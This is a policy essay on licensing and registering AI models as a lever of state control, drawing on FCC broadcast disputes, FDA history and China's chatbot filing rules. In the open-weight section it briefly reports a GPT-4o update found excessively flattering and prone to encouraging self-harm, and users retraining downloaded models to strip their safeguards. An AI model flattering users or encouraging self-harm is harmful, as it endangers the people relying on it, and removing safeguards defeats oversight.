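# Licensing and registration of AI models as instruments of state control

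## What are licensing and registration of AI models?

Licensing and registration are legal requirements that a government can place on AI models, on the companies that develop them or on the services that companies build with them. The practical difference lies in what a developer may do while officials read the file. Suppose a company has finished a new chatbot model. If the law only obliges the company to notify an office, it sends in a description and launches on the day it had planned. If the law requires a license, it sends in the description, usually with test results, and then waits, because a launch without the office's consent would be illegal. Officials who receive a notification learn that the model exists. Officials who grant licenses can keep it from the public. Registration, which means entry on an official list, can sit close to either. (A license in this sense is official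 permission. It has nothing to do with the copyright terms, also known as licenses, that software companies attach to their products.)

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, a huge set of numbers that store what it has learned. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) points out that the weights amount to a single computer file, and that anyone who obtains it is about as well off as if they had paid for the training themselves. Most leading companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. If a company instead publishes the file for download, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

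Most licensing proposals target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term in roughly this way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, also requires that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A law that defines frontier models only by their capability relative to other models will always cover some developer. If the law also makes danger a condition, an official has to judge what counts as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise to put into a statute.

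### From notification to license

Notification gives an authority knowledge and nothing more. If officials dislike what they read, they have to find some other law to act under.

Registration adds an official list, usually with a penalty for staying off it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes the usual pattern across American industries: a firm files documents, often pays a fee, and updates its entry when the facts change. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), proposes a detailed version for AI. Developers would report a model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security arrangements and its test results before offering it to the public, and would check the entry twice a year. An authority with such a list knows whom to inspect, fine or sue. If it must register every model whose paperwork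 is complete, it can delay a launch only over missing paperwork. It gains a licensing power if it may refuse to register a model or remove one from the list.

Under mandatory testing, the authority tests the model or orders the developer or an outside laboratory to test it. This gives the authority evidence of what the model can do, beyond the developer's own description. If testing must come before release, the authority also gains control over when the model launches, because the developer has to wait for the test. If the rule requires only testing, the developer may still release a model that did badly.

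Certification goes beyond testing because a certifier declares that the model meets a standard. Where certification is voluntary, a developer without a certificate loses only the customers who care about one, so Anderljung and colleagues rank it as a milder option than a supervisor with power to fine. Where the law forbids selling a product without a certificate, the certifier can block the sale by refusing one, so certification works as a license. Aircraft are the standard example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of plane before anyone may produce and sell it. The FAA first puts the plane through ground and flight tests that it designs with the manufacturer. A certifier normally works from a standard that existed before the application, so a refusal has to name the requirement that the product failed.

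Guha and colleagues define a license as authorization to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. An activity that requires a license is therefore illegal until the authority grants one. The authority can refuse a license, attach conditions to it, and often revoke it later, as financial supervisors can with banks. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for licensing in which the law requires a minimum of experiments and the license depends at least partly on them. Its model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold.

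Licenses also differ in how much discretion they give the authority, meaning its freedom to decide without being bound by published criteria. Two statutes that both use the word "license" can give very different amounts. A vaccine maker knows in advance that its file must contain preclinical and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer, and a draft label, whereas the US Treasury considers exemptions from sanctions case by case.

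Rules can also move along the scale over time. Belfield (2024) outlined and supported such a path in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies first tell the government about a planned training run. As models grow more capable, regulators also ask for a risk assessment, and eventually they may approve or block the run. Each stage uses the paperwork and staff of the previous one, which makes the next step easier to take, whether or not it is justified.

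### Points at which approval can apply

A model passes through several stages before the public can use it, and a government can require a license or registration at any of them.

The earliest point at which a regulator can act is when a company buys or rents computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running together, which are expensive and hard to hide. Belfield would let companies accumulate that many chips only if they submit to oversight. The regulator does not need to understand the model at this point because it does not exist yet.

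The next stage that can be licensed is training. In Salvador's scheme, a developer planning to use more computation than some high threshold needs a "Training Authorization", which specifies the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and security measures that the regulator has verified. During training, the regulator and developer write down the requirements for the finished model and the experiments that would show it meets them. If the experiments succeed, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions of lawful deployment. The main argument for starting this early is that a model's weights can be stolen or leaked before launch. Requiring approval before training gives the regulator the most control, but nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Regulators therefore use the quantity of computation as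 a proxy, and Belfield noted that 10^26 operations had emerged as a common threshold for extra scrutiny.

The next stage is internal use, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines as a provider making a model available within its own organization instead of releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use affects everything later released to the public, because companies use their most capable systems to build the next ones faster. It also finds that current rules do not clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment, so a system in daily use inside a company can escape regulation.

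Then the developer either publishes the weights or opens access through an interface, and the two call for different kinds of control. The weights are published once, while access through an interface continues from day to day on the company's servers. An authority can therefore approve interface access for only some customers, or withdraw its approval after six months and expect the withdrawal to work.

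The last point is the sale of an application, such as a diagnostic tool for hospitals. Some registration proposals apply only at this point, to models used in areas like law enforcement or biometric identification, and the FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI. If an authority refuses approval here, it keeps one product out of one market, but the developer can still sell the underlying model for every other purpose. The authority therefore has far less power over the developer than it would if the model itself needed approval.

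A government can combine these gates. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which at the time supplied the computers OpenAI used to train the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train there and another to offer the resulting model to customers. Smith also described a simpler design with a single license at deployment, which the regulator grants only if the developer trained the model safely and securely. That license can also govern the earlier stages, provided the developer knows the conditions from the start.

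### The case for approval before release

In the summer of 1937, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity before the company shipped 633 crates. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

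Salvador uses this story to argue for requiring approval of frontier AI. Besides the death toll, the story shows that penalties have a limit. They deter a company only from risks it knows about, and Massengill had not checked for any. AI developers can be in the same position even when they do check because, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and stay undetected until after release. Only a rule that requires testing before release, and makes release depend on the result, can address such dangers. A court order would also do little for the victims of a very large disaster, since a company can pay out no more than it owns.

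Inspectors could collect Massengill's bottles, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight AI model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can stop distributing the file, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have. Users can also train a downloaded model further to remove its safeguards, and they have done so with thousands of open-weight text models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on open-weight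 AI, also treats it as a basic fact that these models cannot be recalled.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that governments have usually regulated after a catastrophe. The United States, for example, set up the FAA in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. The aviation industry survived that collision and learned from it, but the paper argues that there may be no later chance to apply the lesson if an AI system exceeds human intelligence and does not share human aims. If that is even a modest possibility, a government that waits for proof of harm is waiting too long.

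This argument is serious but has weak points. Guha and colleagues, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, recalled that people had worried in 2010 about amateur biologists building viruses at home, and that little came of it. They asked how much a language model adds to what someone planning a poisoning could already find in a library, and whether controlling laboratories and materials might do more good. Their objection is weaker now, because Casper and colleagues report that developers of closed models describe their own systems as approaching critical risk thresholds, and cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only 6 to 12 months.

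A harder problem is testing whether a model is dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply applying the drug approval model would suit the risks of frontier AI, and Smith, who favored licensing, admitted that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy. If tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, licensing still causes delay and gives officials discretion, but it adds little safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice governments face the "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is good, they may regulate badly, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may happen first.

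Restricting open weights also has drawbacks, because they let outside researchers study near-frontier models and spread control of the technology beyond a few companies. On balance, the safety case for requiring a license looks strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a highly capable model, since nobody can undo the release. It is weaker for access through an interface, which the provider can cut off, though some harms would happen too fast for that to help. For ordinary applications, it is no stronger than the case for regulating any other product.

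Even the narrow version requires an official who can block a model before the public has seen it, based on a judgment about what it might do. The official has this power whatever the specific concern is. The main question about AI licensing is therefore what else a government can do with the power besides prevent the harms that justified it.

### Why legal names mislead

The consequences for a developer who proceeds without approval are a better guide to whether a law creates such a power than the law's title is.

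Pesticides sold in the United States must be "registered", but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of each one before registering it, so the procedure is a license. Guha and colleagues write that regulators do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, and that even a disclosure requirement can work as a license, or even a ban, if only a few companies can afford to comply. China's filing procedure for public chatbots is also nominally a registration but in practice requires approval.

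The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose is a borderline case between registration and licensing. They intend it to be light and say it should contain no licensing requirement, but they would also require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered. A developer without an entry would then have no lawful business customers. As long as entry is automatic, any developer can avoid this by registering. But if a later government gave its officials grounds to refuse entries, the means of enforcing a refusal would already be in place.

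A rule can also be weaker in practice than its name or wording suggests. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and violators can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55 percent had broken the reporting rules, while the responsible agencies avoided punishing anyone.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) warns that an arrangement short of formal licensing can still leave developers unsure how much influence the government has over their releases. In the United States, a 2026 executive order set up a review of frontier models that was, by its own terms, voluntary and not a license. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, when the developer Anthropic then decided to widen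 access to two of its models, the White House responded by invoking its powers over exports.

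## How does the power to approve give a government leverage?

Officials who must approve a product before it goes on sale can often get things from the firm that the law doesn't require it to give. They rarely need to threaten a refusal, because both sides know that the firm is ready to sell and the officials are in no hurry.

By the time a developer asks permission to release a frontier model, it has already paid for the chips, electricity and researchers, and it cannot recover that money by withdrawing the application. While it waits, it loses revenue, rivals keep selling, and the model goes out of date. The delay costs the authority very little, since it pays its staff either way. An official might then ask for something no rule requires, such as a change in how the model answers questions about a border dispute, or a commitment to build the company's next data center in a particular region.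 The firm could refuse and might well win in court, but a lawsuit takes months, and agreeing ends the wait.

Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $30 million a week, and its lawyers think that refusing an official's request would bring a 50 percent chance of an eight-week delay. Eight weeks of lost sales come to $240 million, so refusing has an expected cost of $120 million. A company that cares only about money will agree to any demand that costs less, even one unrelated to licensing. If the official wants the model to avoid some subject and retraining it costs $5 million, the company comes out $115 million ahead by agreeing. The public record then shows an application that the authority approved on time. Because no application is ever refused, observers can learn almost nothing about the authority's power from the number of refusals.

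How much a firm will pay depends on how much complying improves its chance of avoiding delay. If agreeing only cuts the chance of delay from 50 to 20 percent, it is worth $72 million to the firm, so officials who do not keep their side of a bargain can extract less. The firm also counts only its own costs. If officials demanded that a chatbot stop discussing a corruption case, the company would lose few subscribers, and the loss would fall on users, who never learn what is missing. Demands about a model's output may therefore be among the cheapest for a company to grant.

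The example leaves out some reasons a company might refuse the deal. Customers and staff could leave if the deal leaked, and a company that expects to face the same officials for years may refuse the first demand so as not to invite a second. The example also leaves out the pressure that delay can put on the authority. An authority that holds up a product people want may have to answer to voters, or to ministers who want the industry to grow. Where that pressure is strong, the official's threat is weaker than in the example.

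### Five uses of the power

Refusal is the most visible use of the power to approve and probably the least convenient, because it leaves a written decision with reasons that a court can examine. It is useful to officials mainly because every applicant knows it could happen.

Delaying an application leaves much less to examine than refusing it. The official can always ask another question, and the applicant may have nothing to appeal until the authority decides.

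An authority can also attach conditions to its approval. Some will concern safety, but a firm that wants to launch next week will also accept conditions that don't, and may even present them as its own idea. These conditions are hard to challenge afterward because the firm, the only party with a clear right to sue, has agreed to them.

A government can gain leverage by approving one firm sooner than another, even if it eventually approves every firm. When a few developers compete for the same customers, a two-month lead over a rival can be worth more than the sales made in that time. Every developer therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the authority, even those with no application pending.

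Self-censorship requires no action by the authority. The firm guesses what would annoy officials and removes it before applying. Since it cannot know exactly what they would object to, it is likely to remove more than they would have asked for.

How far an authority can go in each direction depends a good deal on how the law is drafted. Vague criteria mainly encourage self-censorship, because firms have to guess what will be approved, but they also let an official find a lawful-sounding reason to refuse an application or attach a condition. Secrecy makes favoritism safer, because a company that never sees its rival's dates cannot easily complain that its own file waited longer. It also makes firms more willing to accept embarrassing conditions. If the license needs renewal, the firm is exposed again at every expiry date, and it usually has more to lose the second time because customers and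 staff now depend on the product. Without a deadline for the decision, the eight weeks in the example could be any length of time, and the lawyers cannot tell the board what the worst case would cost.

### Press licensing in England

Printing was one of the first industries in which governments required approval before release. In 1643 the English Parliament, then at war with the king, ordered that no book be printed without a licenser's approval. John Milton replied the next year with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet he published without a license.

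Much of Milton's case against licensing concerned its effect on books that the licenser would approve. An author who thought of an improvement while the book was at the printer had to get fresh permission, perhaps several times, or let the weaker version stand. Milton thought capable people would soon give up the tedious work of licensing and leave it to the ignorant or the careless. A licenser who wanted to stay out of trouble would approve only what most people already believed. Milton still accepted punishment after publication for harmful books, and he did not extend his tolerance to Catholicism.

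Parliament did not take the advice, and after the monarchy returned it passed the Licensing of the Press Act 1662. The Act divided books among licensers by subject. A secretary of state, for example, licensed works on history and politics. The Act also limited the number of master printers and restricted where they could work. The crown made Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, surveyor of the press, with the job of policing printers. For a time it also gave him the exclusive right to publish news, the most political thing they printed.

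The Act had to be renewed to stay in force, and in 1695 the House of Commons let it lapse for good. Members complained that the law set no limit on the licenser's fee, that the London booksellers' guild used the system to protect its monopolies, and that imported books sat in the customs house until they spoiled. They said little about freedom of speech. The unlimited fee and the open-ended wait gave officials leverage over anyone who needed their approval. Newspapers multiplied after the lapse, and London had a daily paper by 1702, although the government could still prosecute for libel and later taxed newspapers.

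The English case shows that officials and favored firms can profit from an approval system in ways that its stated purpose does not explain. It is a limited precedent for AI because the Act openly required licensers to judge opinions, so it cannot show that a power created for safety comes to be used for political ends.

### Broadcast licenses in the United States

American broadcasting is a closer parallel to AI licensing, because its licensing law was not written to let officials choose which opinions could be aired. A television station uses public airwaves and needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which judges whether the station serves "the public interest". The FCC must also approve the transfer of a license to a new owner, which gives it a say over media mergers.

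In 2025 Paramount, the owner of the CBS network, needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. President Trump was suing Paramount over the editing of a CBS interview. On July 2 Paramount announced a settlement under which it would pay $16 million toward Trump's future library, according to a letter by House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025). Later that month Skydance pledged to end its diversity programs and appoint an ombudsman to look for bias at CBS News, and the FCC approved the deal. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had held up the decision until the commission received assurances about news operations, according to the trade publication The Desk (2025). A free-speech lawyer quoted in the magazine Reason (2025) called the affair "an unconstitutional shakedown."

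Carr gave a different account. He said that the ombudsman would answer to CBS and that the company itself had proposed the idea, according to Communications Daily's *Carr Defends Skydance/Paramount Conditions in PBS Interview* (2025). That may be true, but a firm under this kind of pressure would be expected to volunteer, so the offer is weak evidence that the company acted freely. TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger* includes a more telling detail. Local CBS affiliates had asked for conditions to stop the merged company from abusing its power over them on fees, and the FCC imposed none, although such fees are an ordinary subject for a merger review.

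The pressure also reached companies outside the news business. The Democrats' letter, which is partisan but relies on press reports, lists T-Mobile and Verizon. Both phone companies dropped diversity programs while they had deals awaiting FCC approval, including Verizon's $20 billion purchase.

In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr publicly criticized the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many local stations, said they would stop carrying Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for several days. Nexstar was then seeking approval for a $6 billion merger, and Sinclair for several station sales and purchases. Bloomberg Government's *FCC’s Carr Holds Sway Over Local TV Stations Eager to Merge* (2025) described the dispute as a chance for station owners to win favor with the commission. In a letter to Senator Schumer,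 Carr (2025) rejected as disinformation the claim that the FCC had threatened licenses over Kimmel. The station owners may also have disliked the remarks, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives, which is partly why this kind of leverage is hard to prove.

The commission went further on April 28, 2026, when it ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for license renewal within 30 days (FCC, 2026). The renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), the commission had not used its early-review power for more than half a century. The order cited an investigation into unlawful discrimination, and Carr repeated that explanation in a letter on the FCC's website. But the order also invoked the stations' "public interest obligations more broadly". It followed months of suggestions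 by Trump and Carr that ABC should lose its licenses over Kimmel, according to TV Technology's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026).

ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued in August. CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* (2026) reports that their lawyer compared the wait for a decision to sitting with one's "head on a guillotine". On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan halted the review on First Amendment grounds. She rejected the FCC's argument that the court could not act because the agency had not yet refused any renewal, and found that the early proceedings alone created a risk "sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

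NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists examples the network's lawyers gave the court of what the pressure had already changed. Kimmel's interview with a Democratic candidate for the Senate went onto YouTube instead of the air. The talk show *The View* stopped hosting candidates in the months before the November elections. When ABC decided not to broadcast a presidential address in July, it streamed the speech online, which the lawyers said it would not have done without the pressure. Streaming needs no broadcast license, so leverage over the licensed part of the company had affected an unlicensed part. These are claims by a plaintiff who needed to show harm, and the FCC was also trying to apply its equal-time rules for candidates to *The View*, which may explain some of the caution. Still, the examples fit the mechanism closely, and they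 all came before any ruling on a license.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, drew a more hopeful lesson. Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, reports that she called the FCC a "paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged". She is partly right, since a firm that sues can win, and the threats would be less effective if enough firms sued. But even ABC, backed by one of the world's largest media companies, waited seven months from the order to the injunction, which came after the elections. The ruling is also preliminary and narrow. Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, report that AliKhan declined to forbid other, unspecified forms of coercion, and that the FCC called the decision wrong on the facts and the law.

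For AI, the long quiet period before 2026 may matter as much as the dispute. Broadcasters rarely lose their licenses, and an observer in 2015 could fairly have called renewal a formality, even though the law allowed early reviews throughout that period.

### Business permits in 85 countries

Routine applications are a better guide than famous disputes to how approval usually works. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) examined the official procedures a small company had to complete before it could legally open in 85 countries in 1999, recording their number, minimum time and cost. To make countries comparable, it used the same hypothetical firm for each, a locally owned company in the largest city with 5 to 50 employees. The study checked the rules with government agencies and local law firms, and assumed that nobody caused delays or asked for bribes.

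The number of required procedures ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic and averaged about 10. The time ranged from 2 business days in Australia and Canada to 152 in Madagascar and averaged 47. Official costs averaged 47 percent of annual income per person. In Georgia an entrepreneur could spend 69 business days and $375 on the procedures, or pay an advisory firm $610 to finish them in three days, so the $235 difference is a rough market price for avoiding the wait.

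The study compared three explanations for why governments require permits. If permits protect the public by screening out bad firms, countries that require more permits should have better products, less pollution and fewer poisonings. If established companies have shaped the rules to their own advantage, those countries should have less competition. If officials create permits so that they can collect something for granting them, which is called the "tollbooth" view, those countries should have more corruption. The tollbooth view is essentially the leverage mechanism with bribes in place of political favors.

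Djankov and colleagues found more corruption where entry rules were heavier, but no sign of better products, cleaner water or fewer deaths. Among countries with similar incomes, ten fewer procedures went with a drop in perceived corruption roughly equal to the gap between Italy and France. The link was stronger in richer countries, which counts against the idea that it merely reflects weak administration in poor ones. More democratic and more constrained governments tended to require fewer procedures, although one might expect them to require more if the purpose were to protect the public.

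These findings are correlations across countries at a single date. Corrupt governments may add permits, permits may lead to corruption, or weak institutions may produce both. The researchers tried to account for press freedom and the quality of courts, and their results held, but they conceded that they could not rule out other differences between countries.

The result is also hard to apply to AI because the imagined firm was exempt from all industry-specific requirements, so the study covers general business paperwork and leaves out the licensing of dangerous products. In addition, a count of procedures is a poor measure of discretion, since a clerk who must stamp every complete form adds one to the total, just as a minister who is free to refuse does. The study is decent evidence that permits create opportunities for officials, but weak evidence about what a single license for a few very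 large AI developers would do.

Later work does support one part of the mechanism, the harm caused by delay. *Red Tape and Delayed Entry* found that countries with slower business registration saw fewer new firms in industries that were expanding worldwide. Delay does the most damage in growing industries, and few have grown as fast as AI.

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Many democracies license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and there is little sign that governments use these licenses to make manufacturers serve the party in power. If approval power led straight to political control, that control should be easy to see in these industries, because their manufacturers spend years and huge sums before they can sell anything, and one authority can stop them.

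The power to approve gives a regulator leverage because even a hint that it may withhold approval can sharply reduce a company's value. In 1987, a suggestion that advisers to the FDA had doubts about Genentech's main drug cut the biotechnology company's share value by a quarter overnight. G. Kirk Raab, who ran Genentech at the time, later described the FDA as "standing there with a machine gun against the pharmaceutical industry". The remark appears in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a history of the agency by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter. In a paper he co-wrote, Carpenter doubted whether drug approval would suit frontier AI.

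Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA's reputation has been both the main source of its power and one of the main limits on it. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes his argument: outsiders judge the agency on whether it makes the right decisions, has the expertise to make them, follows proper procedure, and acts decently and free of improper influence. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the public finds the agency compelling because people believe it has kept them safe. An official who traded approvals for political favors would put that reputation, and the power that comes from it, at risk.

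Concern for its reputation also affects how an agency weighs delay. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx, the deaths become public. If it holds back a useful one, patients notice, and people with AIDS and cancer have campaigned loudly against slow reviews. Delay therefore hurts the agency, which the invented example assumed it would not. *Regulating by Repute*, another review, contrasts this account with the public choice theory that officials serve their own interests, and notes Carpenter's view that drug regulation went well for decades.

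But the FDA has demanded things that its statute did not clearly require. According to the Reason Foundation review, FDA investigators in the 1950s claimed a right to examine personnel policies at drug factories. The agency also began to ask whether drugs worked, in addition to whether they were safe, years before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so in 1962. Its approval power therefore expanded beyond its original purpose, mostly toward what the agency's own experts considered good science.

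Some of the same tools have also protected the public. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the sedative thalidomide for more than a year by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better data. The drug caused severe birth defects in Europe, and Kelsey's persistence kept it off the American market. At the time, an outsider could not easily have distinguished her requests from obstruction.

Aircraft makers work under even more specific rules. Published standards specify, for example, how a plane must behave when an engine fails, and test pilots can check whether it does. Foreign authorities also examine the same aircraft before their own airlines can fly it, so an arbitrary refusal in one country would stand out. In the best-known recent failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator had relied too heavily on the manufacturer's own staff, which is close to the opposite of political control.

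Nuclear power has been more political. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, largely because the county and the state refused to cooperate on evacuation planning. The dispute was over whether the plant should run at all, which those officials saw as a question of safety, and they had no reason to want different electricity from it.

The evidence in all three industries is partly an absence of scandals, and successful pressure of this kind would often leave no trace. Still, if officials had routinely traded approvals for political favors, decades of lawsuits, accident inquiries and congressional hearings would probably have exposed more of it.

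### Whether the same restraints would hold for AI

Regulators can apply measurable criteria to AI only in part. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, and nothing suggests that this gave anyone political leverage. Regulators can measure the error rate of a program that looks for tumors in scans, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test. They can measure some specific dangers, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, but these tests are still immature. A standard like "trustworthy" or "unbiased" would give officials about as much discretion as the "public interest" standard gives the FCC.

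Building a professional reputation takes much longer than passing a statute. The FDA's predecessor began work in 1906, and the agency gained its standing through episodes like thalidomide that ordinary people could understand. A new AI authority would have to use its power while still building that standing. *Certified Safe* recommends several preparatory steps before any approval requirement applies to frontier models, and these might help. It is also unclear whether the public would punish the authority for a bad delay. Unlike patients waiting for a particular drug to treat their disease, people waiting for a new model do not know what it would have done for them. The loudest complaints are therefore likely to come from the developer, which has an obvious interest in approval.

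The biggest difference between AI models and drugs is that models produce speech. A health minister gains nothing politically from the chemistry of a blood-pressure pill. But American politicians have intervened when a drug carried political meaning. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA when it was ready to let younger teenagers buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, and a federal judge later found the decision politically motivated. The FDA also came to require advance approval of written material about medicines, including package inserts and even marketing brochures for doctors.

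A chatbot produces words, and people ask it about elections, wars and the conduct of ministers, so in this respect its developer is much more like ABC than like Genentech. The developer is also in a weaker position than either company when an official asks for a change. Genentech could not have altered its drug to please a politician without restarting its trials, and ABC would have had to take a popular host off the air in front of millions of viewers. A developer can change how a model answers one kind of question in a few days, and few users would notice.

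## How does China's filing system work?

Chinese developers often make changes of this kind before releasing a chatbot to the public, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tests it first and can delay the release until the answers are acceptable. The CAC also runs much of the country's internet censorship. The procedure is called *beian*, usually translated as "filing", which suggests that a company only has to submit forms. That was roughly true in 2022, when the CAC began to collect filings on algorithms.

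### From filing after launch to approval before it

The rules that took effect in March 2022 covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed, rank search results or assign orders to delivery riders. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation of the rules, a company had to file within 10 working days of starting its service. The filing included the company's name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. If the papers were complete, the authorities had 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish it. If something was missing, they had to notify the company and explain why within the same period. The rules separately required a security assessment, after which officials could tell a company to fix problems by a deadline. But the filing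 articles gave officials no ground for rejecting a complete filing because they disliked the algorithm.

The duty applied only to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that the later rules reuse. Roughly, it means services that can influence what people think or help them organize. Chinese rules from 2018 had applied it to forums, chat groups, livestreams and similar channels. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not define the phrase, and a chatbot is not obviously like a forum, since each user talks to it alone. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It found that the phrase covers all the usual public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products sold only to businesses.

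A second set of rules, on "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video), took effect in January 2023. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* traces these rules to the spread of deepfakes. The rules kept the filing procedure and extended it to companies that supply the technology to others. The search company Baidu therefore has two filings for its ERNIE model, one for the public app and one for the products it sells to businesses.

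ChatGPT's success then prompted rules for generative AI in general. The CAC's draft of April 2023 explicitly required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final version, which took effect on August 15, 2023, reads as a milder law. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), limits the duty to services covered by the public-opinion phrase, does not specify when the assessment must take place, and refers companies to the 2022 filing procedure. The CAC also dropped a proposed rule that would have given developers three months to retrain a model after learning that some content had become illegal.

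Article 4 requires the services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred, and requires measures against discrimination and inaccuracy, rules that many other governments would also want for chatbots.

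Under the 2022 rules, a chatbot developer could launch first and file within ten working days, just like a video app. In practice, the CAC kept the old algorithm filing but added a second, much more demanding procedure for public generative AI, in which officials test the model before launch. Lawyers call this the "large model filing", a name that regulators did not use when Bit Wise was writing. One lawyer explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later". Officials thus moved from registration after launch to approval before it by changing how they handled applications, without amending the 2022 rules.

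### One chatbot's route to a filing number

A company in Guangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public normally begins with the algorithm filing. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for this step: a signed commitment, a description of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment report, and the text that the authorities will publish. Bit Wise found that this step is largely a formality.

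The large model filing takes far more work. The company must show where its training data came from, with a license for each open-source dataset, a contract for purchased data, collection records for material gathered online, and consent from users whose conversations it used. It samples the data for forbidden content, writes rules for the workers who label examples, compiles a list of keywords to block, and prepares thousands of test questions. Then it tests the model and describes the results in a safety self-assessment. The company submits this report with its user agreement, labeling rules, keyword list and test questions. The regulator therefore receives a detailed account of what each company thinks its model should not discuss.

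The provincial office passes the file up to the national CAC, and the company creates accounts so that officials can try the chatbot. It is less clear who runs these tests. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own, others said that the offices only forwarded documents, and some lawyers believed that the CAC had outsourced the work to other agencies. There is no official information about what the testers ask, but the insiders all agreed that controlling content would be the priority.

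If the testers object to an answer about, say, a territorial dispute, the company retrains the model or adds a filter, and the officials test it again. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat the process for a long time. Sabio (2026) writes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a full filing can take several months and that no national rule guarantees a processing time. Sabio adds that a common reason for delay is that the written file describes a safeguard that is missing or ineffective in the product. Sabio's firm sells help with filings, so it gains if the process sounds difficult, but its description of repeated testing matches what the lawyers said two years earlier.

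Once officials are satisfied, the company receives a filing number, which the authorities publish and the company must display in the product. The company must also reassess the model after any "important" update, a term the technical standard does not define. Bit Wise found signs that officials and companies keep talking after the launch, much as they do with social media.

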